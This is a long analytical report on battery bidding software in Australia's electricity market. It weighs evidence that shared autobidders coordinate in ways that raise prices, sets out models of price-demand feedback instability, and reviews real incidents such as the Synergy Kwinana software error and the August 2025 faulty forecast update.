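Those Tesla figures are also consistent with an owner that simply wants high prices. The test counts an owner's other batteries in the region, but not its coal or gas plants. Eschenbaum's matching assigns the Tarong battery to Tesla's software, and the battery's owner is Stanwell, Queensland's largest electricity supplier, which has plenty of other output that earns more when prices are high. Eschenbaum replies that if this motive explained the result, a matched placebo group would fit just as well as the real one. That is a good argument for attributing the remaining third of the effect to shared software, but not the whole effect.

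### Other explanations

The effect is strongest in bids made just before dispatch, when price forecasts are most accurate. For Tesla, λ explains 19.8% of the gain in bids submitted less than 15 minutes ahead, 2.6% in those submitted up to an hour ahead, and nothing in earlier ones. The opposite pattern would be expected if some of the missed profit appeared only because the test uses the actual price, while the software had to bid on a forecast.

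Unrecorded costs are harder to rule out. Eschenbaum calculated how large a hidden cost of discharging, such as a warranty restriction, would have to be to explain the bids just as well as joint profit does. For Tesla, no cost would be enough in two of the four share ranges, and in the other two the required cost is $16 and $59 per MWh. For Fluence, it is only $8 to $28 across the four ranges. He compares these figures with $11, the largest change in his estimates of stored energy's value when he made the calculation finer or coarser. But that comparison tests only numerical precision, and the model could still be missing a cost. His estimates of the energy's value for a half-full battery in the evening are typically between $74 and $132, so an error of $8 to $28 would not be extraordinary.

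A shared forecast could also produce bids that look like the result of shared interests. Batteries on the same software tend to offer power at similar prices at the same time. If the forecast is too high, they will all hold back too much, and each owner will miss some profit. An extra megawatt from any of them would then displace offers from the others, which sit at nearly the same price. The profit an owner misses by holding back would therefore rise along with the loss that selling more would cause the software's other customers, even though nobody had put any weight on joint profits. The placebo groups don't fully rule this out, because they match the real groups in size but not in how closely their offers move together.

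Half of the 14 batteries matched to Tesla's bidding software are only "probable" matches, usually because the owner bought Tesla hardware, which normally comes with that software. Random matching errors would tend to hide an effect. But batteries with the same hardware may also have similar warranties and operating limits, which could make their owners cautious at the same times.

Nobody outside the providers has seen the code that would settle the matter. A program that maximised joint profits would also have no obvious reason to start restraining its bids at a share of 30%. Its restraint should fade gradually as the provider's share falls, because it has less to protect, but for Tesla the explained gain drops abruptly from 25.2% to 0.5%. Eschenbaum considers this a real threshold, though its exact position is uncertain because he has only 273 Tesla battery-intervals in the 20–30% range,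 against 2,721 in the 40–50% range.

### What it costs

Eschenbaum estimates that the restraint costs consumers about $5.5 million a year. He attributes $3.1 million of this to Tesla's customers and $2.4 million to Fluence's. For each affected interval, he takes the altered bid that would have earned the owner most, multiplies the resulting fall in price by regional demand, and scales the total up to all evenings. The median fall is $1.28 per MWh and the largest is about $59. The annual cost averages about three cents per MWh across all the electricity that NEM customers use.

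He calls this figure conservative, because it changes one battery's bid at a time and a group acting together could move the price further. But it could also be too high, because the calculation holds all other bids fixed, whereas rivals might respond to a lower price by offering less. It also includes bid changes that would have been worthwhile even after counting the other customers' losses in full, and joint profit cannot explain why those bids weren't changed. The figure covers only today's fleet, and batteries make up 46% of the 64 GW of projects that were seeking a connection in December 2025, so the same behaviour could become much more expensive.

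### Five reasons for doubt

Declan Kelly of Flow Power gave five reasons in WattClarity for doubting that tacit collusion is a serious risk in the NEM. He was answering the AEMC staff paper, which is mostly about separate algorithms that learn to respond to one another. Eschenbaum tests whether one company's software favours its customers as a group, a simpler behaviour that requires neither learning nor retaliation. Some of Kelly's reasons therefore apply better to separate learning algorithms than to shared software.

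Kelly expects that algorithms would need complete control to collude, and says that owners impose their own limits and strategies on them. Fluence (2026) agrees, and adds that bids dictated by a trader can look exactly like automated ones. Eschenbaum cannot tell them apart either, but half of the bids he tested arrived less than about eight minutes before dispatch. The effect is concentrated among late bids, when a trader has little time to step in.

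**Owners want different things.** A battery may belong to a retailer with other plants, operate under a long-term contract or provide services to the network. Kelly thinks this makes it harder for strategies to align, and Modo Energy (2025) found that batteries on the same autobidder can perform very differently. This is a real obstacle for separate learning programs, but a smaller one for a provider, which already knows all its customers' settings. It is a bigger problem for Eschenbaum's test, because he cannot see the contracts that make owners different.

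If most batteries followed the same strategy, Kelly argues, they would flatten the price spikes they hoped to profit from, and an owner could earn more by doing something else. Eschenbaum's figures suggest that the extra earnings would be small. He isolated the sampled cases in which a change would have helped the owner but cost the provider's other customers more. Over ten months, the owners gave up $28,600 in these cases, and the other customers kept $54,200. The sample covers about a third of the eligible intervals, so the full loss might be around $85,000, or $4,500 for each of the 19 batteries. By Kelly's own figures, an average 100 MW battery earned $15 million in 2024, so an owner would hardly notice the loss and would not change provider because of it.

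Kelly argues that providers have no reason to collude, because collusion is illegal and would bring customers marginal gains at best. The small sums support him, since a company would be foolish to risk prosecution for them. But software could hold batteries back without anyone intending it. A provider may train its forecasts on periods when many of its batteries discharged together, and so overestimate how far one battery's sales will push the price down. Its software would then hold each battery back too much. A provider can also have a motive. Eschenbaum mentions that Tesla's standard arrangement includes a share of the revenue. In the worked example, an owner forgoes $60 so that other customers keep $100, which leaves the customers $40 better off as a group. A provider that takes a percentage of everyone's earnings gains from that, even though the owner it is bidding for loses.

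**The NEM may be too complex for tacit collusion.** Kelly suspects that its many participants and rules may make tacit collusion impossible, even for very advanced AI. He contrasts the NEM with the market of an alleged cartel of American potato processors, which was concentrated and used a single platform. His earlier and more worried WattClarity post, *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets*, explains that competitors on such platforms never exchange information directly, but each uploads it to a black box that recommends a profitable price. Parts of the NEM look more like the potato market than the number of owners suggests. In the intervals behind Eschenbaum's result, an average of 2.2 firms owned the provider's batteries near the margin. In Queensland and Victoria, batteries are more than twice as concentrated by provider as by owner. Complexity may even increase reliance on providers,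 because few newcomers can handle it themselves.

Kelly argues more broadly that autobidders let new companies compete with the old generators, and the AEMC staff also expect them to lower barriers to entry. Fluence estimates that by the end of 2027, companies that had never bid this kind of plant before will control about 40% of a 10.5 GW battery fleet. Such competition could easily be worth more than $5.5 million a year. It also doesn't require a dominant software provider. Kelly describes the bidding software market as fairly easy to enter, and Eschenbaum found no effect where a provider's share was below 30%.

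Fluence flatly denies that algorithmic collusion is occurring in the NEM, mainly because Mosaic doesn't learn its bids by trial and error. That is a reasonable answer to the simulations of Q-learners but not to Eschenbaum, because an ordinary optimiser can maximise either the profits of one battery or the combined profits of twenty. Fluence also says that owners have every incentive to sell when the price is profitable, because otherwise they will miss out. Eschenbaum bases a test on the same assumption and reports cases in which Fluence's customers missed out on profitable sales.

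### Petrol stations and rented flats

Evidence from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, points in a similar direction. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. They used decisions at brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect, because stations that choose it may differ from those that don't.

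In an earlier version, Assad and her co-authors estimated that the software raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If the software only helped a station forecast demand or cut costs, a single adopter should have benefited too. Separate programs may have learned not to undercut each other. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) also discusses a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which the software provider, as the hub, coordinates its customers. Assad and her co-authors had to infer adoption from prices, so they could not establish whether two rivals used the same program.

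*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) is the study closest to Eschenbaum's, but it identifies the software provider. It examined rents in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. RealPage's YieldStar and a competitor called LRO dominated the market until December 2017, when RealPage bought LRO. During the recession of 2008–2010, landlords who used such software charged lower rents than similar landlords who didn't, and filled more flats. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and left more flats empty. Much of the software's effect was therefore to make rents follow the market faster, similar to the batteries' response to scarcity.

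But Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of joint pricing. Where more competitors used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats, which faster reactions alone should not cause. In a formal test, they found evidence of joint profit maximisation among users of the same program, but no significant evidence of it between users of different programs. They estimate that joint pricing added US$25 a month to the rent of an average flat, across 4.2 million flats. The test result was no longer significant for the merged company after 2017, perhaps because RealPage kept the two systems separate.

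Like Eschenbaum, Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms, and they do not try to explain how the coordination arises. The two studies use different data and tests, but both find that firms maximize joint profits with competitors that share their software provider and not with those that use another provider. This agreement makes it less likely that Eschenbaum's result is an artifact of his method, although he took some of the logic of his test from theirs.

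Pooled information may still explain part of what looks like collusion. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing data can change prices even when every firm maximises only its own profit. They propose to work out which rents in the rental market could result from better information alone, and which are so high that landlords must have expected punishment for undercutting. A battery provider has a similar information advantage because it can see how much energy all its customers currently have in store, while AEMO's figures for individual batteries arrive a day late. The public record cannot show whether a provider uses one customer's data in another's bids.

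## How reactions to the same price can make a market unstable

Batteries with different owners, software and forecasts can act at the same moment because they all respond to the same published price. When the price falls, thousands of batteries may start charging at once. The extra demand raises the next price, the batteries stop charging, and the price falls again. This can happen without anyone trying to influence the market. Whether the swings fade or grow depends mainly on how strongly the batteries react and how long their reaction takes to affect the price.

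### A loop between price and demand

The simplest version has two numbers. Let b be the rise in price, in dollars per MWh, for each extra megawatt of demand. Let e be the fall in demand in the next interval, in megawatts, for each extra dollar on the price. The market is balanced at the price and demand where neither would change.

Suppose demand is x megawatts above that level. The price is then bx dollars too high, so in the next interval demand is ebx megawatts too low. In symbols,

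xₜ₊₁ = −be · xₜ.

The minus sign means demand alternates between too high and too low. The swings shrink if the product *be* is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and continue unchanged if it is exactly 1.

With b = 0.05 and e = 10, the product be is 0.5, and each deviation is half the size of the one before. With e = 25, be is 1.25, and each deviation is a quarter larger than the one before. In the table, both markets start with 100 MW too much demand.

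| Interval | Demand, e = 10 | Price, e = 10 | Demand, e = 25 | Price, e = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 MW | +$5.00 | +100 MW | +$5.00 |
| 1 | −50 MW | −$2.50 | −125 MW | −$6.25 |
| 2 | +25 MW | +$1.25 | +156 MW | +$7.81 |
| 3 | −12.5 MW | −$0.63 | −195 MW | −$9.77 |
| 10 | +0.1 MW | less than 1 cent | +931 MW | +$46.57 |

A real market could not follow the last two columns forever, because batteries fill up or run empty and prices reach a cap or a floor. The swings would then stop growing, but they might continue.

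The instability comes from the delay between a price and customers' reaction to it. Suppose a new factory permanently adds 100 MW of demand, and customers submit bids showing how much they would buy at each price. The operator can then find a price and a quantity that are consistent with each other, and total demand rises by 100/(1 + be) MW. That is 67 MW with e = 10 and only 44 MW with e = 25, so more responsive customers make this market steadier. If customers instead react to the previous price, the balanced levels are the same, but the market with e = 25 never settles at its balanced level.

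In practice, b also changes during the day. In the earlier market with three plants, two extra megawatts change the price only when they bring in a more expensive plant. A group of devices that is harmless at noon could therefore destabilise the market on an evening when supply is tight.

### Comparing the responses of consumers and producers

Producers in the simple model supply 1/b more megawatts for each extra dollar, so the product b × e is the consumers' response divided by the producers' response. In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011), Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter proved a more general result centred on the same ratio.

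In their model, consumers pay the wholesale price but submit no bids. The operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of the last megawatt needed. Let θ (theta) be the consumers' price elasticity divided by the producers', taken at whichever price makes it largest. The market is stable if θ is below 1. Even then, small random disturbances can cause large swings, because the upper limit on the average proportional change in supply from one interval to the next is

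C / (1 − θ),

where C depends on the size of the disturbances. The limit is 2C when θ is 0.5, 10C when it is 0.9 and 100C when it is 0.99. A market can therefore become very volatile well before it becomes unstable.

A ratio above 1 suggests that a market may be unstable but does not prove it. In one of the paper's examples, the ratio of ordinary elasticities reaches 2, yet the market settles because part of demand does not respond to the price. Better forecasts gave less protection, since the simulated markets still failed to settle from every starting point once θ exceeded about 1.05, even when the operator predicted demand from a weighted sum of several past intervals.

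Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated single days with five-minute prices and an average demand of 4 gigawatts. In one simulation, they cut fixed demand to 7.5% of its usual level and let the rest respond to the price. Prices became 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In another, they kept 70% of fixed demand, and volatility rose by a factor of 2.3. The two simulations also used different costs and preferences, so the share of responsive demand explains only part of the gap.

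Electricity customers today are far less responsive than this, but few of their devices are automated. A battery can go from idle to full power within minutes, and Roozbehani and colleagues expected storage to bring markets closer to the limit.

Customers who can postpone their consumption tighten it further. *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) models customers who are worse off when they wait and who expect the next price to equal the current one. These customers respond to the change in price since the last interval, using less than they need after a rise and catching up after a fall.

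If e now stands for the response to each dollar of price change, the market is stable only when the product be is below 1/2. The limit halves because a price that alternates between $1 too high and $1 too low changes by $2 each time. The market with be = 0.5, which settled within minutes in the table, would now swing forever. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, prices settled at a ratio of 0.48 and diverged at 0.51.

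This limit is probably too strict, because the paper simplifies the model by using customers' strongest reaction throughout. In the exact solution, customers react less when they have many intervals left in which to catch up. The paper also shows that a penalty for departing from planned consumption widens the stable range. A small penalty stabilized the market that had diverged at 0.51.

### Why household batteries fall into step

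These models treat all customers as a single customer. But households use electricity at different times, and their random ups and downs largely cancel. If they act independently, the variation in their total demand, relative to its average, shrinks with the square root of their number, so for 10,000 households it is one hundredth of what it is for one. A shared price signal weakens this canceling because it leads households to change their demand at the same time.

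*Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) simulates many households that each own a battery and use 0.5 kilowatts (kW) on average. Their demand varies independently, but they all see the same hourly price. The price is random, with the average and spread of German intraday prices from 2014 to 2020.

Each battery's controller has a maximum price at which it will charge, and this maximum rises as the battery empties. The battery charges at its full rate when the price is below the maximum, and the household runs on stored energy for as long as it can when the price is above it. The researchers chose the maximum prices that minimised a single household's costs, and gave every household the same battery and settings.

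A 40 kilowatt-hour battery cut one household's electricity bill by more than three quarters, but batteries made total demand on the grid much more uneven. Without them, total demand stayed close to its average and never reached twice that level. With them, it was near zero in many hours, near its maximum in many others, and in between less often. If each battery charges at 2 kW, the maximum is 2.5 kW per household, or five times the average.

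Some peaks occurred when prices were not at their lowest. After a long expensive spell, nearly all the batteries were empty and set to charge even at high prices. The first substantial fall in price then started them all charging, even if electricity was still fairly scarce. Making the batteries larger eventually made extreme peaks rarer but higher.

Han and colleagues did not let this demand affect the price, so their simulation shows synchronisation without feedback. In a real market, a peak five times the average would raise the price and discourage some of the charging. The simulated households were also unusually alike. The study therefore shows how a common signal can synchronise devices whose owners behave independently, but it overstates how far they would stay synchronised.

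### Air conditioners that bid for power

Thermostats can synchronize even when they submit bids and the price responds. In *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, Nazir and Hiskens (2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners in a local market under transactive control, in which each device bids for power and runs only if its bid is at least as high as the market price.

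Every five minutes, each air conditioner bids between US$10 and US$50 per MWh, and it bids more when the room is warmer than its owner's chosen temperature. A coordinator collects the bids and starts from a base price set outside the local market. If the successful bids would require more than 70% of the air conditioners' combined power, the coordinator raises the price until demand is within the local line's capacity.

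The main experiment had three stages:

1. For six hours the base price was US$42. Few devices bid enough to run, so the rooms warmed up. They had started at different temperatures, but after about 200 minutes they were nearly the same.
2. The base price then fell to US$20. Most devices now bid enough to run, and total demand hit the limit of the line. The coordinator raised the price and demand stayed flat.
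3. After another six hours the base price fell to US$9. Groups of air conditioners switched on together, cooled their rooms, lowered their bids and switched off together. Total demand swung widely and repeatedly hit the limit.

The long period of high prices had removed the differences that normally keep air conditioners from running at the same time. Giving the owners different preferred temperatures didn't prevent the swings, because a bid depends on how far the room's temperature is from its target, and those distances still converged.

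In another run, demand fluctuated sharply even though the base price moved only between US$20 and US$30. Many bids had clustered just above or below the price, so a small price change switched a large group on or off.

Nazir and Hiskens's findings therefore complicate the case for collecting bids. In each auction, the coordinator knew exactly how much power the devices would buy at each price over the next five minutes, but not what they would need later. An auction could balance supply and demand perfectly and still leave a thousand rooms warming up together, so that their devices would need power at the same time in the next one.

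### Batteries that overshoot

A recent simulation from Belgium shows how similar behaviour could arise among large batteries. Electricity companies there must balance their purchases and sales, but the grid operator rewards them for deviating in a direction that helps the system. It publishes a price every minute to guide them, with a delay of about two minutes.

In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) added batteries that follow this price to Belgian data for 2023. A battery discharges at full power when the latest price is above one threshold, charges at full power when it is below another, and otherwise does nothing. The researchers derived three sets of thresholds from the previous year's prices, for owners with different attitudes to risk.

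With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With more, the savings shrank, and from 450 MW onwards the costs were higher than with no batteries. The batteries kept responding to a shortage after they had covered it, which created a surplus. The operator then had to pay for reserves to correct that surplus.

The batteries' owners had little reason to stop following the price. The operator calculates payments from the average imbalance over 15 minutes, in which a surplus in one minute cancels a shortage in another. As the number of batteries grew, the one-minute imbalances changed markedly while the 15-minute averages stayed almost the same, so the payments did not reflect the oscillations. Profit per megawatt fell, but following the price remained profitable even when it raised the operator's costs.

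Bruninx and colleagues tried two alternative price formulas that the Belgian operator had proposed. One, which gives less weight to small amounts of very expensive reserve power, led to the lowest costs once there were 300 MW or more of batteries. But costs fell and then rose under all three formulas.

The batteries in this simulation never adjust their thresholds or consider their own effect on the price. Real owners would probably notice that the price tends to reverse soon after they respond, so the 450 MW figure is a poor forecast of when Belgium's market would become unstable. The simulation is better evidence about incentives, because it shows that a harmful response can stay profitable for each owner.

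Crowding can also remove the profit. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade in a local auction every 15 minutes. One household that charges from 11 am to 3 pm and discharges from 6 pm to 10 pm gains about €1.13 a day. As more households copy this schedule, they raise the midday price and lower the evening one, and the gain turns negative at around 210 to 240 households. Owners would then have a reason to do something else. Two of the four versions of the learning programs did, selling the energy they started with and then leaving the batteries nearly empty, and one of these two earned the highest average profit of all.

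These oscillations can occur without market power or collusion. Roozbehani's consumers and producers treat the price as given, and the Belgian batteries follow a signal that the operator publishes to get their help. An owner with market power would react less, as in the Columbia model of battery withholding. This can raise costs for buyers, but it would also weaken the feedback loop behind the oscillations.

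If a provider has many customers, its software could avoid overshooting by predicting their combined effect on the price and holding some of the batteries back. But it could also use that prediction to protect the customers' joint profits.

### How far the price corrects itself

Many simulations overstate the danger because they leave out how the price responds. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 18 simulations of how home batteries affect local grids. Almost all found that the batteries created new peaks in demand, and none let the batteries affect the wholesale price.

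Hirth then ran a simulation both ways, with German data for 2025. The simulated local grid had 100 households, half of them with solar panels and a battery that stores 8 kilowatt-hours and charges at up to 4 kW. He assumed 190,000 such grids, so that there were enough batteries to move the national price.

| | Fixed prices | Prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the grid's peak imports | +83% | −6% |
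| Hours a year with all batteries at full power in the same direction | 169 | 7 |
| Average correlation between two batteries | 0.88 | 0.54 |

Peak imports here are the average over the busiest 1% of hours. When the price responds to charging, batteries that charge in the cheapest hour raise the price in that hour, so some of the charging moves to nearby hours.

A short calculation shows how much this spreads the charging. Suppose national demand, after subtracting wind and solar output, falls by r gigawatts (GW) an hour until the middle of the night and then rises at the same rate. The batteries fill in the bottom of this V until demand, and therefore the price, is flat. If they fill it to a depth of D gigawatts, the filled part is a triangle with a height of D and a width of 2D/r hours. Its area is the energy they take in, E, so

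E = D²/r, and D = √(rE).

On the night Hirth examined, r was 3.9 GW an hour and the batteries took in 76 GWh. Their charging therefore peaked at about 17 GW, although they could have drawn 38 GW.

The wholesale price gives less protection if batteries are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, because it depends on demand across the whole country. Batteries in a wealthy suburb can overload the local transformer without affecting the price much. Larger devices can also be a problem. When half the households had an electric car that charged and discharged according to the price, peak imports rose by 324% with fixed prices and 24% with responsive ones. In Hirth's companion study, *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026), letting the cars sell power back raised peak exports by 115% with fixed prices but lowered them by 6% with responsive ones.

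These results describe a market that has already reached its balanced level. Hirth calculates that level directly, assuming that electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers' batteries will respond. The loop models test whether a market would reach that level, so the two approaches don't contradict each other. The market with e = 25 in the table at the start of this section also has a balanced level.

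Hirth explains how a market with identical batteries can fail to reach a stable outcome. Once the batteries' charging has made several hours equally cheap, their owners have no reason to prefer one over another, and a retailer can't tell which they will choose. If one hour becomes slightly cheaper, every battery switches to charging in that hour. If retailers expect this and buy more power for that hour, it becomes the most expensive, and the batteries switch to other hours.

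Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Flexible Demand*, simulated a similar failure in a market modelled on the Nordic one. Utilities predict the next day's demand from past consumption and buy power accordingly, which sets the price for each hour. Flexible customers respond by moving their consumption away from the expensive hours. This makes the predictions wrong, which the paper calls "a never-fulfilling prophecy", and the utilities have to pay for corrections on the day.

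Total costs fell when a small share of customers were flexible, but rose sharply when a large share were. Flexible customers paid less than the others whatever their share, so each still had a reason to stay flexible, as in Belgium.

Kühnlenz and colleagues doubt that better predictions would help much, because customers can always respond after the utility has bought its power. Hirth is more optimistic because a retailer that predicts badly loses money, and if it doesn't improve, trading firms can profit by correcting its mistakes. His argument is convincing when devices differ and respond gradually, since their total response is then predictable. It is weaker when thousands of copies of one program all pick the cheapest hour, because a tiny error in the predicted prices can shift all of them to a different hour.

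### What damps the loop

**Random delays.** Suppose that each device responds to a new price with probability q, and otherwise carries on as before. On average, the deviation in demand becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)xₜ − q·be·xₜ = [1 − q(1 + be)]xₜ.

In the unstable market, be was 1.25. If half the devices respond in each interval, the factor in square brackets is −0.125, so a deviation of 100 MW shrinks to 12.5 MW and then to less than 2 MW. The market is stable as long as q is below 2/(1 + be), which is 0.89 here. If the response were stronger, with be = 4, q would have to be below 0.4. However, having fewer devices respond in each interval also slows their response to a real shortage.

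A limit on how fast demand can change has a similar effect. If every device moves only halfway to its preferred level in each interval, the equation is the same as with q = 0.5. A fixed limit in megawatts is less effective because it caps the size of the swings but doesn't end them. If total demand in the unstable market can change by at most 100 MW per interval, a small deviation grows until demand alternates between 50 MW too high and 50 MW too low.

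The limit's effect also depends on who faces it. Roozbehani and colleagues expect ramping limits on consumers to stabilise the market by making demand less responsive. But they cite a model by Cho and Meyn in which limits on how quickly generators can change their output contribute to volatile prices.

If batteries start charging at many different prices, a small fall in price activates only a few of them, and retailers can predict the total response more easily. Differences between devices help only if they make the devices act at different times. The air conditioners had different target temperatures but still synchronized, and a long period of high prices can leave batteries of many different sizes empty at the same time.

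When devices submit bids and the operator clears them together, it can take their response into account before it sets the price. The bids work better if they cover more than one interval. Kühnlenz and colleagues tested "exclusive groups", a type of bid that European power exchanges already offer. For example, a utility might offer to buy 100 MWh at 2 am or at 3 am, but not both, and the auction selects whichever fits best. In their simulation, exclusive groups preserved the savings however many customers were flexible. However, the utility needs enough control over its customers' devices to make them follow the chosen schedule.

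Large batteries in the NEM already submit bids that AEMO clears together, and their price bands let the auction accept part of a battery's power instead of all or none of it. Both features make the simplest form of the loop unlikely among plants that bid, but they wouldn't apply to household devices that only respond to the published price.

Bidders can also react to one another through AEMO's price forecasts. Suppose the forecast shows a high price at 7 pm, and many autobidders move their sales from 6 pm to 7 pm. The next forecast may then show a high price at 6 pm, and the software may move the sales back. The bids don't affect power flows until dispatch, so these swings are harmless if they fade before then. If they don't, the batteries' output at 6 pm will depend partly on which forecast their software used last.

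## Recorded incidents and warnings from real power systems

No known blackout began with autobidders reacting to one another. Bidding and forecasting software has caused costly trouble in real power systems, but the best-documented cases each came from a fault in a single program. In other cases, bidders may have upset one another's plans, as in the example of batteries moving their sales between 6 pm and 7 pm, but the evidence for this is thinner.

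### A bug in one battery's bids

Synergy, a company owned by the state of Western Australia, has a 100 MW battery at Kwinana, near Perth. The state's wholesale market is separate from the NEM and much smaller, and its rules forbid sellers from offering power at more than their reasonable cost of production. From late 2023, an error in Synergy's trading software set the battery's offer prices too high. The state's Economic Regulation Authority estimates that the error added about $9.5 million to wholesale costs over eight months and brought Synergy about $850,000 in extra revenue (Heynes, 2026, *Synergy fined AU$1.2 million over Kwinana battery software error*).

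The battery also charged at around $250 per MWh when it could have bought power more cheaply at other times of day, according to the news site RenewEconomy. A battery that returns 85% of the energy it takes in would have to resell that power at about $294 per MWh to recover the cost. Charging at the wrong time can therefore also raise later offer prices if the software bases them on cost.

Synergy received less than a tenth of what its error cost the market. Most of the rest presumably went to other sellers, who were paid the same inflated price. The problem may have been hard to see in Synergy's own accounts. By Kelly's figures, an average 100 MW battery in the NEM earned $15 million in 2024, so an extra $850,000 over eight months would be easy to miss.

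The regulator fined Synergy $1.2 million in September 2026, about two years after the overpricing ended. It accepted that the error was unintentional, and Heynes reports that Synergy had corrected the software, cooperated and admitted the breach. The fine is larger than Synergy's gain but about an eighth of the cost to the market. Synergy must also give full details of the fix, which the regulator can send to an independent auditor.

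A bug in one bidder caused all of this and cost the equivalent of about $14 million a year. That is more than the $5.5 million a year that Eschenbaum estimates consumers lose in the much larger NEM because of restraint by Tesla's and Fluence's software, which he suspects is coordinated. The bug could also have been mistaken for deliberate withholding. Western Australia's cost rule gave the regulator a standard to check the offers against. The NEM has no such rule, so similar offers there might have attracted less attention.

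### A software update that reached 34 power plants

On 19 August 2025, a faulty update to one company's forecasting software disturbed the NEM's whole mainland grid. Wind and solar farms can send AEMO their own forecasts of how much they will be able to produce, and a single provider may supply them for many plants. The update set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero between 11:45 am and 12:15 pm, according to AEMO's notice in WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025).

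AEMO's dispatch program therefore told the plants to produce nothing and brought in other power to replace them. But the wind and sunshine had not changed, and many of the plants kept producing about as much as before. At one point the gap between their targets and their actual output reached about 1,700 MW. WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025) quotes AEMO's account of what followed:

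- At 11:52 am, the grid's frequency rose above its normal range, which ends at 50.15 hertz.
- At 12:06 pm, it peaked at 50.21 hertz.
- The provider found the error and withdrew all its forecasts. AEMO's systems then switched automatically to AEMO's own forecasts, and AEMO also increased the amount of frequency regulation it was buying.
- The frequency returned to its normal range after about 19 minutes.

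No blackout followed, but the surplus used up reserves that the grid keeps for emergencies. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) warns that another failure during such an error, or a large error that nobody corrects, could lead to a chain of outages. AEMO plans to examine this risk in its 2027 review.

This incident shows how much damage a shared program can do, although it was neither a bidding error nor an interaction among bidders. The errors averaged 50 MW per plant. Had they been independent, they would have partly cancelled, typically leaving a total of only about 290 MW, but they came from one update and all had the same sign. A faulty update to a widely used autobidder could affect many batteries in the same way.

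Recovery from a failure in battery bidding might also be harder, because AEMO does not keep a spare set of bids for each battery. It had a substitute ready for wind and solar farms because it already produces its own forecasts for them.

### Price forecasts that bidders can upset

AEMO's price forecasts give bidders a common view of the hours ahead, but each rebid can change them. *Balance of Power*, Prakash's doctoral thesis on the NEM, compared forecasts made up to 24 hours, two hours and 15 minutes ahead with the prices that followed. Errors of more than $300 per MWh had become more frequent and more severe.

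This is expensive for a battery that relies on the official forecasts. Suppose the price is $150 per MWh at 6 pm and the forecast for 7 pm is $400. The battery waits, but shortly before 7 pm other plants move capacity into lower price bands, and the 7 pm price is $90. The battery earns $60 less for each megawatt-hour it held back than it would have earned at 6 pm. Prakash estimates that errors in the official forecasts could reduce a battery's revenue from buying low and selling high by 6% to about 50%.

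Prakash then investigated whether rebidding was responsible. The quantity of bid data rose sharply twice during the move to five-minute settlement, once when plants could first submit separate quantities for each five-minute interval and again when the new payment system began. Prakash recommends that AEMO run its forecasts more often. The thesis also suggests that policymakers consider tighter limits on bidding, to encourage strategies less likely to cause sudden swings in the forecasts, so Prakash evidently regards rebidding as at least part of the problem.

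That does not show that autobidders are destabilising one another. Much of the evidence comes from 2021 and earlier, and the NEM had only 261 MW of large batteries at the start of 2021. In several regions, large errors that year peaked in June, four months before five-minute settlement began. Traders at coal and gas plants also rebid, and a single late rebid can spoil a forecast even if nobody responds to it.

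Large errors in price forecasts can arise without any rebidding. In the earlier market with three plants, a demand forecast that was two megawatts too low could have caused a $70 error in the price forecast. When supply is tight and the next offer is near the cap, the same mistake can cause an error of thousands of dollars.

To find a feedback loop, researchers would have to follow successive forecasts and rebids within a single afternoon and check whether batteries moved their sales to one hour and then back. A rising number of errors would not be enough to show a loop. AEMO publishes both the bids and the forecasts needed for this test.

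Poor public forecasts could also strengthen the largest software providers. If AEMO's forecast is unreliable, owners have more reason to pay for a private one. A few popular private forecasts would then replace one public forecast, and rivals who used other software would not know what those forecasts predicted.

### Two spikes to the cap in South Australia

On the evening of 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia twice reached the cap, which was then $20,300 per MWh. At that price, five minutes of electricity costs about $1.7 million for every 1,000 MW of demand, before accounting for contracts. *Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time* (Heynes, 2026) reports that the state's 15 large batteries together earned about $324,000. One battery, Mannum, made an estimated $151,740, almost half the total, while another, Templers, lost $35,410.

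The Templers and Lake Bonney batteries were charging while the price was at the cap. Heynes reports average rates of 3.5 MW and 1.4 MW respectively, but also says one battery was charging at 95 MW. The higher figure may be a brief peak, since charging at 95 MW for a full five minutes at the cap would cost about $160,000.

Sahand Karimi, the chief executive of OptiGrid, which sells battery optimisation software, gave Heynes several possible reasons for buying at such a price. AEMO may have instructed the battery to charge, or the equipment may have needed it. The battery may also have still been reducing its charging rate from a target set five minutes earlier, when power was cheaper. But Karimi says that in many cases the battery's own bids are the cause. If the software forecasts a price spike later, it may offer to charge "at almost any cost" so that the battery is full in time.

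A battery cannot profit by buying energy at the price cap and reselling it, because the later price cannot be higher than the cap. Even if it resold at the $20,300 cap, a battery that returns 85% of its energy would recover only $17,255 of each $20,300 it spent. A charging bid at the cap is therefore a mistake unless it has some other justification, such as a contract or a technical requirement.

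Batteries could also cause a price spike by charging in advance of one. If many of them expect high prices at 7 pm and charge at 6 pm, their demand may push the price up at 6 pm instead. A few megawatts can be enough when supply is very tight. The revenue figures for 21 June cannot show whether this happened, because they would look much the same if a power station had failed or a gas plant had offered power at a very high price. An analyst could test the idea by rerunning AEMO's dispatch program without the charging bids and checking whether the price still reached the cap.

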